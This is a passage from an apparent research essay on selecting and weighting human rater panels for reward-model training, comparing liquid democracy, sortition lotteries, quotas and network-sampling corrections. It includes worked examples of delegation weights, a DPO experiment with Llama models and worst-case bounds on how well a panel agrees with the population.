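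On the ten-person network with two seats, the algorithm picks D, with four votes, and E, with three. H, I and J have no route to either of them and lose their votes. D is an awkward choice, since D chose to delegate. MaxMinAbsorb differs from the simplest rule only if people in the middle of chains will accept a seat. If the developer considers only people who have agreed to judge, the slate with the largest minimum is the k heaviest final delegates, because final delegates don't pass votes to one another.

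Grossi and colleagues prove that the method satisfies a condition called Clique-Entitlement, which selection by PageRank or expected voting weight can violate. The condition requires that if everyone in a group names everyone else in it, and the group has no links to outsiders, the group gets its proportional share of seats, rounded down. When each person can name only one delegate, such a group can have at most two members, and two people out of thousands are entitled to a small fraction of a seat, which rounds down to zero. The guarantee therefore matters only when people can name several delegates, and Grossi and colleagues prove that finding the slate is then NP-hard.

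Papasotiropoulos and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee that doesn't have this problem. Their method gives each of n people a budget of k/n, and a seat costs 1. People pay towards seats for those their chains reach, which leaves them less to spend on later seats, so a large group can't buy every seat. If a group's budgets total at least ℓ and its members' chains all lead to the same ℓ or more people, then at least ℓ of the people the group can reach get seats. The method runs in polynomial time even when people name several delegates, although the time grows with the square of the number of people.

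They tested it on links among 1,490 political blogs from the 2004 US election, after randomly deleting blogs from one side. When the smaller side had lost most of its blogs, the version based on PageRank still underrepresented it, and a plain random draw did better. A variant that handles budgets differently, combined with another measure of influence, closely matched the true proportions. A link from one blog to another isn't a delegation, so these results are weak evidence about which version would suit a trust network.

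### Drawing the candidates first

A developer could combine lotteries with delegation, although *Why a European Citizens' Assembly should replace sortition with liquid democracy* treats them as alternatives. The developer would draw candidates by lot from the whole population, ask whether they are willing to work as raters, and publish a list of those who agree. Everyone else would then delegate their vote to someone on the list. No votes would be lost on delegates without seats, because the seats would be filled before people delegate.

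*Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) analyses this arrangement, assuming that each person picks the candidate whose views are nearest to their own. If opinions lie on a line and the median decides, weighting candidates by their number of followers never moves the result further from the population's median, and often moves it closer. Over many separate yes-or-no questions, one candidate tends to dominate, which the paper calls a "dictatorship of the best expert". Rating is more like the second case, since it involves thousands of comparisons with two possible answers each. A developer could therefore pay for a large panel and still have one person's ratings decide almost everything.

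People would also have to choose among strangers, which gives up the personal knowledge that makes delegation attractive. Letting votes pass along the original trust network until they reach a candidate wouldn't help much, because if the lottery picks 145 people out of a million, a chain of five steps has less than one chance in a thousand of reaching any of them.

A random list can also miss whole groups by chance. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) reduces that risk while still giving each of the n people exactly a k/n chance of one of the k seats. The method places people in a space where similar people are close together, and expands a circle around each person until one contains n/k people. The lottery must pick at least one person from that circle, and the process continues with everyone not yet covered. Whatever panel is drawn, no group could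 fill its fair share of seats with its own choices and make every member more than six times closer to their representatives.

| Method | Who gets the two seats | Votes whose delegate has no seat |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest | P and Q | 35 lost, unless R, S and T delegate again |
| Lottery by weight | P in 80% of draws, T in 10% | no effect in that draw, but they improved their delegate's chances |
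| Proportional slate | P and Q, unless people who delegated also accept seats | go to the first seated person on the chain, or are lost |
| Candidates by lot | two random volunteers | none, if everyone picks a candidate |

The lottery by weight seems the best starting point for a rating project. It respects people's choice of delegate without requiring reluctant people to judge. But the weights need to be spread fairly evenly. If a few people hold most of the votes, drawing the candidates first is safer, though it gives participants less choice.

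### The weighted loss

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the usual training loss for a target population of raters, from which the developer samples one rater at a time. Delegation adds one step to this sampling. After picking a participant at random, the developer follows that participant's chain of delegations to a final delegate, and then picks one of the final delegate's comparisons at random. The developer trains the reward model to minimise the average loss over comparisons picked this way.

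Suppose that rater i has judged Nᵢ comparisons. Each comparison has the same Bradley–Terry loss as before. The first average is over the rater's own comparisons:

Lᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) × the sum of the losses on i's comparisons

Of all the participants with a seated delegate, a share wᵢ / Σw have chains that end at i. The chance of picking i is therefore wᵢ / Σw, and the second average is

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ

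If a developer skips the first average and multiplies each comparison's loss by the rater's weight, rater i's total influence is proportional to wᵢNᵢ. Suppose now that all five final delegates have seats. P, Q, R and S judge 100 comparisons each, while T has more free time and judges 2,000.

| Rater | Weight | Comparisons | Influence with both averages | Influence without the first average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
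| P | 40 | 100 | 40% | 21% |
| Q | 25 | 100 | 25% | 13% |
| R | 20 | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| S | 10 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| T | 5 | 2,000 | 5% | 51% |

T has the support of five people out of 100 but more influence than everyone else combined. Uneven workloads are normal. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people rated conversations with chatbots. The median rater completed 26, and a long tail completed many more.

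This matters more if busy raters have different tastes from the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports one statistic about its raters' judgements twice, first counting every case equally and then every rater equally. The results differed by less than one point in each category. That is mildly reassuring, but those raters had no delegated weights and nothing to gain from doing extra work. In a delegation scheme, a rater who wants more influence than their followers gave them could get it by rating faster.

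The first average is unnecessary when the developer assigns comparisons in proportion to weight, so that P does eight times as many as T. A plain average over all comparisons then gives every rater the right influence, and adding weights would repeat the mistake of counting the weights twice.

### The effective number of raters

Five raters with unequal weights give a less reliable average than five with equal weights, because the result depends heavily on one or two people. Suppose that each rater's average loss varies independently around the same mean with variance v. The variance of the weighted average is then v × Σw² / (Σw)². With n equal weights it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

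n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Weights of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 sum to 100, and their squares sum to 1,600 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,750. The effective number of raters is 100² / 2,750, or about 3.6, so the developer pays five raters but gets the precision of fewer than four equally weighted ones.

Hiring more people may not help. If P keeps 40% of the weight and the developer divides the other 60% equally among a thousand raters, the effective number rises only to about 6.2. It can't exceed 1/0.4² = 6.25 while P keeps that share. Extra comparisons from P don't help either, because they only measure one person's preferences more precisely.

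The formula treats raters as a random sample whose differences are noise, but people who deliberately gave their votes to a nurse might not mind that the result depends on her. The effective number shows how much the result would change if someone else with the same following replaced her. Developers should publish it alongside the panel size.

### An experiment with lottery weights

The sortition experiment by Sana and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of delegated weights. They used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, scores for the competing responses, and details about the raters. They converted the scores into 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 raters.

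*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced the selection method, LEXIMIN. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically invite thousands of random people. Only 2 to 5% accept, and some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Filling these quotas requires giving people from groups with few volunteers a higher chance of selection.

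LEXIMIN makes volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. It chooses a lottery over panels that meet the quotas, making the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. There are too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and keeps adding the panel that would most improve the lottery, until no other panel would improve it.

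Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older algorithm on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, the older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Under LEXIMIN, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26% and 65% of the chance they would have had in an equal lottery without quotas. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

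Sana and colleagues set quotas to match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet them had 145 members. For the hard panel, they drew 145 raters by lottery and trained only on those raters' 5,737 comparisons. For the soft panel, they kept all the raters and weighted each by πᵢ, their chance of selection in the lottery. In both cases, they first averaged over each rater's own comparisons.

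The soft panel's loss equals the hard panel's expected loss. The hard panel's loss is the average of Lᵢ over its k members. Rater i is a member with probability πᵢ, so the expected loss over all possible draws is (1/k) Σ πᵢLᵢ. Every panel has k members, so the probabilities sum to k and the expected loss equals Σ πᵢLᵢ / Σ πᵢ, which is the soft panel's loss. Training with the soft panel therefore amounts to training on every panel the lottery could have drawn, weighted by its probability.

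The researchers trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with DPO. They trained one version on the unweighted full pool and another on a subset of 230 raters that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States. To judge the results, they used a constitution of 75 principles for chatbots that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, which gave 15,000 rankings. In the scores below, first place out of five earns 4 points and last place earns none.

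| 8-billion-parameter model | Raters | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No training on ratings | none | none | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the full-pool model, the hard panel's model won with a probability of 0.618 (95% interval 0.602 to 0.634) and the soft panel's with a probability of 0.520 (0.506 to 0.534). The hard panel's model also beat the one trained on the US subset, with a probability of 0.576. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and the soft panel's lead over the full pool grew from 0.04 points in the smallest model to 0.08 in the largest.

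The identity suggests that 0.618 is not the benefit of choosing representative raters. On average, the hard and soft panels have the same loss and so represent the same mix of people. The hard panel's much larger gain probably comes from something else. It may be luck, since the researchers drew only one panel. Their intervals reflect variation among the rankings and would not show how much another draw might change the result.

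Repetition may also explain why the hard panel's model came first. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the full-pool model trained on each comparison twice, while the hard panel's model trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times. The hard panel's model also moved further from its starting point. To check whether this distance explained the result, Sana and colleagues trained it for fewer steps, until it had moved about as far as the others, and it still came first. But it had still trained on each comparison about 12 times, so this check doesn't rule out repetition.

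The soft panel's 0.520 is therefore the better guide to what reweighting achieves, and it is a small gain. Some of that gain may come from averaging by rater rather than from demographic weighting, because the full-pool model did neither and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The judge was also an AI model, GPT-5.2, which had written the questions too. Its rankings were fairly consistent with each other, but that doesn't show they were correct. It chose the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, more often than it chose the soft panel over the full pool. Length correlated only weakly with rank overall, so it is unlikely to explain the order of the models, but it could account for part of a two-point lead.

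The panel was an odd stand-in for the US public, since only 56 of its 145 members were based in the United States. Another 27 were in the United Kingdom, and most of the rest were in other countries. The researchers recruited from all countries because there were too few US raters to fill the quotas. A panel can match US figures for age and religion even if most of its members live elsewhere. But this panel's model beat the one trained on the US subset, which makes it harder to credit the result to better representation of Americans.

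### Replacing lottery chances with delegated weights

The soft panel's loss works with any nonnegative weights, so a developer could use delegated weights by replacing πᵢ with wᵢ and leaving the averaging by rater unchanged. Sana and colleagues also divide the loss in each small training batch by the batch's total weight, which keeps the size of the training steps stable. This would also help with delegated weights, which can vary much more than lottery chances.

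The identity holds only if some lottery can select each person with a probability proportional to their weight. Because no probability can exceed 100%, nobody may hold more than 1/k of the votes for a panel of k people, the same limit as for Stitch. If someone holds more, a developer can still train with the weighted loss, but it no longer corresponds to the average of any set of equal panels.

That limit also keeps the soft panel's weight from concentrating in a few raters. No rater in the experiment could have more than 1/145 of the total weight, so the effective number of raters could not fall below 145. Delegation sets no such limit, and one person with 30% of the votes would reduce the effective number to 11 or fewer. A developer could cap weights at 1/k, but would then have to decide what to do with the votes above the cap. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* describes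 Minimax, an alternative to LEXIMIN, as minimising the highest chance of selection, but neither method can limit how many people name the same delegate.

Delegation would remove the demographic correction. LEXIMIN gives more weight to people from groups that are scarce among the volunteers, and treats two people with the same recorded traits equally. Under delegation, weight would instead go to people whom others trust, so two women of the same age, education and religion could have weights of 1 and 10,000. A developer could add quotas to a delegated panel, but would then sometimes have to choose a person with fewer votes over one with more.

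The win rates don't carry over either, because they measure the effect of matching US demographics, whereas delegation weights raters by whom other raters trust. PRISM contains no delegations, so rerunning the experiment with delegated weights would require new data. A developer could ask a group of raters whom they would trust to judge for them, have everyone rate anyway, and train two models on the same comparisons, one with equal weights and one with delegated weights. Since everyone would have rated, the developer could also check how often the final delegates agreed with their followers.

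## Whether a panel chosen by peers resembles the population

Without quotas, a panel chosen by liquid democracy will have the same share of women, young people or conservatives as the population only if people name delegates in that proportion, and those delegates do the same when they pass votes on.

In *Selecting Representative Bodies* (2023), Revel, Boehmer and colleagues compared liquid democracy with sortition in one mathematical framework, and liquid democracy did better on their measure of proportionality. But that measure concerns votes, and a panel can score well on it while resembling only its most popular members and not the population.

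### A five-person comparison

The framework starts from a representation matrix, a table of how well each person could represent each of the others. Revel and colleagues treat each person's row as the chances that they would name each of the others or stand as a representative. In their example, A and B belong to one party and C, D and E to another. A and E are extreme candidates who want power, so they always stand. B and D would never accept anyone from the other party, while C is a moderate who might.

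| Person | Would name | Share of votes | Share of weight, liquid democracy | Average share of weight, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A (always) | 33.3% | 39.6% | 20% |
| B | A (2/3) or B (1/3) | 13.3% | 9.8% | 20% |
| C | B (1/3) or C (2/3) | 21.3% | 18.7% | 20% |
| D | C (2/5), D (1/5) or E (2/5) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 20% |
| E | E (always) | 28.0% | 28.0% | 20% |

The share of votes counts only the people who name someone directly, including themselves. Under liquid democracy the votes then travel. C would never name A, but C names B a third of the time and B names A two-thirds of the time, so A ends up with C's vote in two cases out of nine. Proportionality requires each person's share of the weight to be close to their share of the votes, and its measure is the largest gap:

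ε = max over all j of |j's share of the votes − j's share of the weight|

ε is 0.06 for liquid democracy, which is A's gain from the chains, and 0.16 for sortition. For proxy voting, where people choose from a fixed list of candidates, it is between 0.13 and 0.33 depending on who stands, and for first-past-the-post it is between 0.33 and 0.86.

Sortition's 0.16 comes entirely from D. A lottery gives D a fifth of the weight on average, which matches D's share of the population, but D would get only 4% of the votes. Direct democracy, in which all five take part with equal weight, also scores 0.16 for the same reason. A body that contains the whole population resembles it perfectly, so a measure that ranks such a body below liquid democracy doesn't measure resemblance. Revel and colleagues note that proportionality could also refer to people's attributes or preferences, and that they model only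 expressed votes.

In the example, a lottery matches the population's traits better than liquid democracy does. A and B's party has 40% of the people, but liquid democracy gives it 49% of the weight. The two extreme candidates are also 40% of the people, but they get 68% of the weight. A lottery gives both groups 40% on average, though a single draw of two people could easily seat A and E.

Liquid democracy does not always beat a lottery on votes either. In the ten-person network used earlier, E has four of the ten votes, counting E's own, but seven of the eight that remain after the count. The gap is 0.875 − 0.4, or about 0.48, while the largest gap for a lottery on the same network is 0.30.

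Revel and colleagues define four more requirements and leave open which mechanisms always meet the first three. Diversity means that anyone who can expect some votes also has some expected weight. Faithfulness means that a person with more votes never has less weight than a person with fewer. Liquid democracy can fail both. In the ten-person network, D has three votes and no weight, while J has one vote and a weight of 1. This is harmless because D chose to pass the votes on.

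Under monotonicity, a person shouldn't lose weight if they alone gain votes. Suppose Ines and Omar both judge. Mei, who has ten followers, names Ines, and two people without followers name Omar. If Mei switches to Omar and the other two switch to Ines, Ines gains a direct vote and Omar loses one, but Ines's weight falls from 12 to 3. The number of direct votes a person receives is therefore a poor guide to how much they will influence the reward model.

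The last requirement, effectiveness, is about avoiding deadlock. It is measured by the number of members needed to hold more than half the weight, which a legislature may want to be small. Raters don't have to form a majority, because training averages their judgements, so a small number only means that a few raters dominate.

### How a minority loses weight along a chain

A group can lose votes to outsiders even when its members mostly trust each other. Suppose a minority makes up 30% of the population. Its members give 60% of their delegations to one another and 40% to the majority. The majority gives 5% of its delegations to the minority. These rates are invented, but it is common for both groups to favour their own members and for the majority to do so almost exclusively.

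If everyone delegates once, the minority holds

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 21.5%

of the votes. If everyone who received votes passes them on at the same rates, the share falls to 0.215 × 0.60 + 0.785 × 0.05 = 16.8%. After t steps it is

11.1% + 18.9% × 0.55^t

so it tends to 11.1%, little more than a third of the minority's share of the population.

The minority's share drifts because, in the first step, votes worth 12% of the total leave the minority and only 3.5% enter it. If the majority gave the minority 17% of its delegations, the two flows would match and there would be no drift, although the majority would still favour its own members. The minority's final share depends only on the rates at which votes leave and enter, so a group that started at 10% or 50% with the same rates would also end at 11.1%.

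In practice, some people end the chain by judging instead of delegating. If each person delegates with probability p regardless of group, the minority's final share is 11.1% + 18.9% × (1 − p)/(1 − 0.55p), which is 24.1% when half the people delegate. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) extrapolates from existing platforms that about 90% of votes in a mature system would be delegated. At that level the minority would keep 14.9%, and at p = 0.999, which is more realistic for rating, 11.2%. The suspended delegations that Grossi and Nitsche rely on to limit the build-up of power would therefore hardly slow the decline in the minority's share. Real chains may be shorter than the formula implies, because people often name someone they know is willing to judge.

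Studies of social networks give some reason to expect a panel chosen by peers to underrepresent minorities. *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) modelled networks in which one group had 20% of the members. When people preferred contacts from their own group, the minority held less than its share of the best-connected positions, unless the groups were completely separate. Having someone as a contact is a weaker tie than delegating to them, but people can delegate only to those they have heard of.

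The minority could keep its 30% share by giving more of its votes to its own members. If the majority's behaviour did not change, it would have to give them 88%. This may backfire if its members also know fewer people outside the group, because fewer majority members might then know anyone in the minority to name. *Stronger together?* (2024) uses the term "homophily trap" for cases in which more contact within a minority reduces its members' opportunities in the wider network.

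### The reply that people chose their delegates

A supporter of delegation can answer that the minority members who named someone from the majority did so by choice, presumably for a reason, and that a system that respects their judgement shouldn't treat the result as an error. On this view, a panel represents people if they authorised it to act for them. *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?*, which draws on the experience of Germany's Pirate Party, similarly describes liquid democracy as a form of representation with its own mechanisms of authorisation and accountability. A critic who points to the 16.8% wants the panel to resemble the population, so the two sides can disagree about the panel even if they agree on the numbers.

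The reply applies better to the first step than to later ones. In the illustration, 40 of every 100 minority members chose a delegate from the majority, but after two steps 62 have a final delegate from the majority. Of those 62, 24 had chosen a minority member who then passed the vote to someone in the majority. They authorised that person to choose for them, and some may be content with the choice. But a member who picked a fellow immigrant to judge whether a chatbot's replies about immigrants are insulting may have cared a good deal about who would do the judging.

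Consent is also a weaker defence when the choice of delegates is poor. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, simulated this with ballots from Aarau, a Swiss town whose residents voted on how to divide a budget among local projects. Nobody delegated in the real vote. The researchers took 222 voters who had also answered a survey, scored their expertise from the answers, and assumed that the lower-scoring half would not vote. This half had a mean age of 43, against 52 to 54 for the others. Without its votes, a free clothes exchange and a boule project lost their funding in the simulation.

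Next, the simulation let the absent half delegate to the most expert tenth of voters, with a preference for delegates of similar age, district and politics. The clothes exchange still went unfunded in 98% of runs and the boule project in 90%. The delegates were older and gave these projects few points, so people looking for a delegate like themselves had too few to choose from. Both projects were funded in every run when each delegate cast the average of their followers' ballots, but a rater could do that only by asking the followers for their judgements, which would defeat the purpose of delegating.

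The simulation assumed that only experts would serve, and its rule for how people choose delegates was a guess. In 20 other city budget votes, the same kind of delegation changed agreement with the full-turnout result by a median of 0%. The Aarau case shows that people who prefer delegates like themselves may not get them when the pool of willing delegates is narrow, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

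### Who receives delegations

Comparing final delegates with the people they represent by gender, age and education would be the obvious test. As of December 2026, no working system appears to have published such figures. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* reported in 2022 that its authors knew of no large, mature and demographically representative implementation. Blockchain organisations publish their delegations, but the accounts are pseudonymous and don't list age or gender.

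There is also little evidence about who would delegate. Li and Pournaras cite the Netherlands, where about one voter in ten uses a proxy in national elections, but they know of no study showing that people who would otherwise abstain start to delegate when a real election lets them. If most of them don't, the network will consist of people who were already inclined to take part. In Aarau, 1,703 of roughly 14,000 eligible residents voted, and city budget votes typically draw only 1 to 3%. Turnout also rises with education. A developer who invites all users to join a trust network should expect similarly low and uneven participation, and delegation can't represent users who never join.

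### What network sampling has learned

Epidemiologists have recruited through social networks for decades and have tested how well the resulting samples match the population. In respondent-driven sampling, which Heckathorn introduced in 1997, researchers pick a few initial participants, called seeds, from a group that has no membership list, such as sex workers. Each seed gets usually three coupons to pass to others in the group, who then recruit more people in the same way. Participants receive a reward for taking part and another for each person they recruit.

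A coupon moves through a network much as a delegated vote does. It tends to reach people with many acquaintances, as Berchenko (2013), in *Modeling and Analyzing Respondent-Driven Sampling as a Counting Process*, explains, and it can't reach people with none. The standard correction assumes that a person's chance of recruitment is proportional to dᵢ, their number of acquaintances in the group, and divides each answer yᵢ by that number:

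estimate = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ)

Suppose half of a population are extroverts with 50 acquaintances each and half are introverts with 10. Long recruitment chains would produce a sample that is 83% extroverts. Weighting each extrovert a fifth as much as each introvert brings the estimate back to 50%.

The correction needs strong assumptions. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009) lists mutual ties and accurate counts of acquaintances among them, and *Respondent-driven sampling bias induced by clustering and community structure in social networks* (2015) adds that participants should recruit at random from the people they know. In *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method* (2010), Lu, Bengtsson and colleagues simulated recruitment on the contacts of a large LGBT web community to see which violations matter. The risk of bias was large when ties ran in one direction, or when people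 recruited others because of traits related to what the study measured. A trust network has both features by design, since trust is often one-way and people pick delegates for how they expect them to judge.

People's counts of their acquaintances are also unreliable. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) covers 53 samples with 36,547 participants from 12 countries. The reported counts were severely skewed and became imprecise above 15. A delegation platform would avoid this problem because it records who named whom, but it wouldn't record the people a participant trusted and didn't name.

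Network samples are also less precise than their size suggests. The review *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* describes simulated recruitment on 85 known networks of sex workers and drug users, in which the variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of a simple random sample. At that variance, 145 people recruited through a network would give about the same precision as 15 to 29 drawn at random. The study behind these figures, *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (2010), concluded that the method as practised may be unsuitable for important parts of public health surveillance.

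A study in Uganda is more informative about delegation, because the researchers had data on the whole population and could see where recruitment went wrong. McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013), in *Respondent Driven Sampling*, analysed a sample of 927 men from the 2,402 male heads of household in 25 villages. The sample included few young men. Recruiters reported offering coupons to 33% of men aged 50 or over, 18% of men in their twenties and only one of the 47 men under 20. Young men who were offered a coupon took part about as often as older men who were offered one.

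Weighting by number of acquaintances didn't help, so knowing fewer people doesn't explain why young men were missing. Interviews suggested that villagers didn't regard an unmarried or childless man as the head of a household, even if the census recorded him as one. Richer men were scarce partly because they were less likely to turn up, perhaps because soap, salt and school notebooks attracted them less. McCreesh and colleagues therefore added a second weight for how often men of each age and wealth group turned up after an offer. This cut the error for wealth by 38% but the error for age by only 2%.

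A developer who knows which final delegates refuse to work could correct for refusals in a similar way. But if people don't think of a 19-year-old as someone who could judge for them, the 19-year-old will get no delegations, and data on refusals won't reveal this omission.

### Correcting the weights

*Graph-Preference Learning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies network corrections to reward models. According to the paper, feedback often comes from people who are more active online or better connected to the platform that collects it, so standard training learns the preferences of the most connected groups. The method uses the relationships among raters to adjust how much each rater's feedback counts, to match a target population the developer chooses. In experiments on simulated networks and on preference data for language models, it recovered the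 target population's preferences more accurately than standard methods and narrowed performance gaps between language groups. It depends on the developer knowing the relevant relationships and choosing the right target.

These corrections conflict with liquid democracy, which deliberately gives more weight to delegates chosen by more people. In network sampling, well-connected people are over-represented by accident, so the researcher gives them less weight to compensate. A developer who divided each final delegate's weight by the number of people they represent, including themselves, would give every rater a weight of 1 and cancel all the delegations.

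The developer can avoid this by applying the correction to the people who delegate instead of the raters. Suppose people under 30 make up 20% of the population but 10% of the participants. The developer could count each of their votes as 2 and everyone else's as 0.89, then follow the chains as usual. This overrides nobody's choice of delegate. It assumes that the young people who stayed away would have chosen the same sort of delegates as those who took part, which is the usual weakness of survey weights. It also does little about drift, because the extra weight leaves the group along the same chains. In the illustration, the minority's share would still approach 11.1% however much weight it started with.

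To correct the drift, the developer would have to reweight the raters. After two steps in the illustration, multiplying minority raters' weights by 1.78 and majority raters' by 0.84 would restore the 30–70 split. People's choices would still decide each rater's weight relative to others in the same group. But a vote that ended with a minority rater would count 2.1 times as much as one that ended with a majority rater, so a minority member who deliberately named a doctor from the majority would have less say.

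Kim et al. (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to secure proportionality during training. Most methods that balance groups need a label for each rater's group, but *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of the work, points out that such groups are often impossible to observe. The algorithm instead estimates from the comparisons how many raters hold each set of preferences, and trains a model that reflects those proportions. This could stop the largest bloc on a panel from deciding everything, but it can't correct an unrepresentative panel, because the proportions it estimates are those of the raters. If drift has cut a minority from 30% to 17% of the weight, the algorithm's target for that minority would be 17%.

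### Quotas on a delegated panel

Quotas guarantee seats for the minority, but they conflict with delegation more openly than reweighting does. In the same illustration, a lottery by weight would give the minority about 24 of 145 seats on average after two steps. A 30% quota would raise that to 43 or 44, so about 19 seats would go to different people than under delegation alone.

After two delegation steps, 32% of the votes held by minority delegates come from the majority, and the share approaches 70% with very long chains. The reserved seats could therefore go to the minority members whom the majority likes best. The panel would then match the population by trait but contain little minority opinion. A developer could prevent this by counting only minority votes for those seats. Each group would then choose its own raters, so the raters would be authorised by the group they represent, but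 people could not choose raters from the other group.

Quotas are less intrusive if the developer applies them to a lottery that picks the candidates before anyone delegates, because no one loses a seat that others had voted to give them. With no onward delegation, there would be only one step, so at the illustration's rates the minority would have 30% of the candidates and 21.5% of the weight. Giving all candidates equal weight would raise the minority's share of the weight to 30%, but the delegations would then have no effect.

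Another option is to let people limit where their vote can be passed. A minority member who delegates to another minority member could ask that the vote never leave the group. If all the minority members who delegate inside the group did so, and nobody else did, the minority's share would approach 27.1% instead of 11.1%. If all the majority members who delegate inside their own group also did so, it would approach 19.7%. Both figures fall short of 30% because 40% of the minority still prefer someone from the majority, and respecting their choices means accepting a shortfall.

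Allowing people to delegate only within their own group seems a better first step than a quota, because the result depends on decisions that people made themselves. But participants would have to disclose their group to the platform, which some minorities have good reason to avoid, and a vote is lost if nobody in the group is willing to be a rater. The restriction also does nothing to include people outside the network. The developer could include them by reserving part of the panel for raters drawn by lottery from the whole population, but the delegated raters would then have a smaller share of the weight.

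## Agreement with the population over thousands of comparisons

A panel that resembles the population may still choose differently, so a developer who wants to test outcome agreement has to compare the panel's decisions with the population's, instead of comparing their members.

*Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a small panel that votes on behalf of a population. In the model, delegation works very well when the panel decides one or two questions, but it can do serious harm when the panel decides thousands.

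### Measuring a panel against a vote by everyone

In the model, n people face m issues, and each person prefers one of two possible answers on each issue. A panel of k people makes the decisions. A person's cost is the number of decisions they disagree with, and the social cost is the sum of everyone's costs. A majority vote by the whole population on each issue would minimize this sum. Meir and colleagues divide the panel's expected social cost by that minimum and look for the preferences that maximize the ratio. A worst-case ratio of 1.3 means that people may disagree with up to 30% more decisions than if everyone had voted.

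Suppose that a share p of the population prefers the less popular answer to an issue, and that the panel picks that answer with probability e. The ratio is then

1 + e(1 − 2p)/p

If one random person decides, e equals p and the ratio is 2(1 − p), which approaches 2 as the minority shrinks. If three random people vote, the minority wins when at least two of them belong to it, so e = p²(3 − 2p). With three voters, the ratio peaks at 1.316, when the minority is about 23% of the population.

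For a random panel of k people with equal votes, Meir and colleagues prove that the ratio is never more than

1 + 3.639/√k

The number of issues doesn't affect the bound, because the panel votes on each issue separately and can't do worse overall than on its worst issue. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population. A direct calculation for a large population shows that the bound is loose.

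| Panel size | General bound | Worst-case ratio, calculated directly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.10 | 1.316 |
| 13 | 2.01 | 1.12 |
| 145 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| 850 | 1.125 | 1.01 |

A large random panel does worst on issues that split the population almost evenly. For a panel of 145 members, the worst case is an issue on which about 47% of the population supports the less popular answer. The panel often chooses the less popular answer on such issues, but this displeases only slightly more people than the other choice would.

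If each judgement has a fixed price, larger panels cost more, and the best panel size grows in proportion to n^(2/3), where n is the population size. A population a thousand times larger therefore justifies a panel a hundred times larger.

### Weighting members by their followers

Suppose a developer draws the panel by lot, and each person outside it delegates to the member who agrees with them most often. Each member then votes with the weight of their followers.

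On a single issue, the weights correct almost any unlucky draw. If the panel has at least one member from each side, everyone can delegate to someone who agrees with them, and the weights reproduce the population's split exactly. The weighted vote favors the minority's side only if every panel member comes from the minority, which happens with probability p^k. With three members, the ratio peaks at p = 1/3 and equals 1 + 1/27, or about 1.04, compared with 1.316 for equal votes.

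With several issues, each member still has only one weight, which applies to every issue. To represent everyone perfectly, the panel needs a member for every combination of answers. Two issues have four combinations, three have eight and ten have more than a thousand, and some combinations may be rare.

Meir and colleagues analyse the case where the minority is the same size on every issue and people's answers to different issues are unrelated. Their proof gives the bound below, but the published proposition has a different factor in front of the exponential.

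ratio ≤ 1 + m × 2^(m+1) × exp(−k / (2m)^m)

For two issues this is 1 + 16 × exp(−k/16), and for three it is 1 + 48 × exp(−k/216). A weighted panel of 145 people therefore has a ratio of at most 1.002 on two issues. For the same panel on three issues, the formula gives about 25, which is too high to guarantee anything. The next table shows the panel size needed to guarantee a ratio of 1.01.

| Number of issues | Weighted by followers | Equal votes |
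|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | about 1,200 |
| 2 | 119 | about 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,831 | about 1,200 |
| 4 | about 38,700 | about 1,200 |

The weighted sizes come from an upper bound, so they may be larger than necessary. For example, five members are enough on one issue. But the bound assumes that answers are unrelated, and other patterns of opinion can be much worse for delegation.

### When everyone delegates to the same faction

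Suppose there are 50,000 comparisons. Three-quarters of the population are ordinary people who each reject the popular answer on 5,000 comparisons, scattered at random, so any two of them disagree on about 9,000. The other quarter are a faction with identical views, who reject the popular answer on 4,000 comparisons. An ordinary person disagrees with a member of the faction on only about 8,200.

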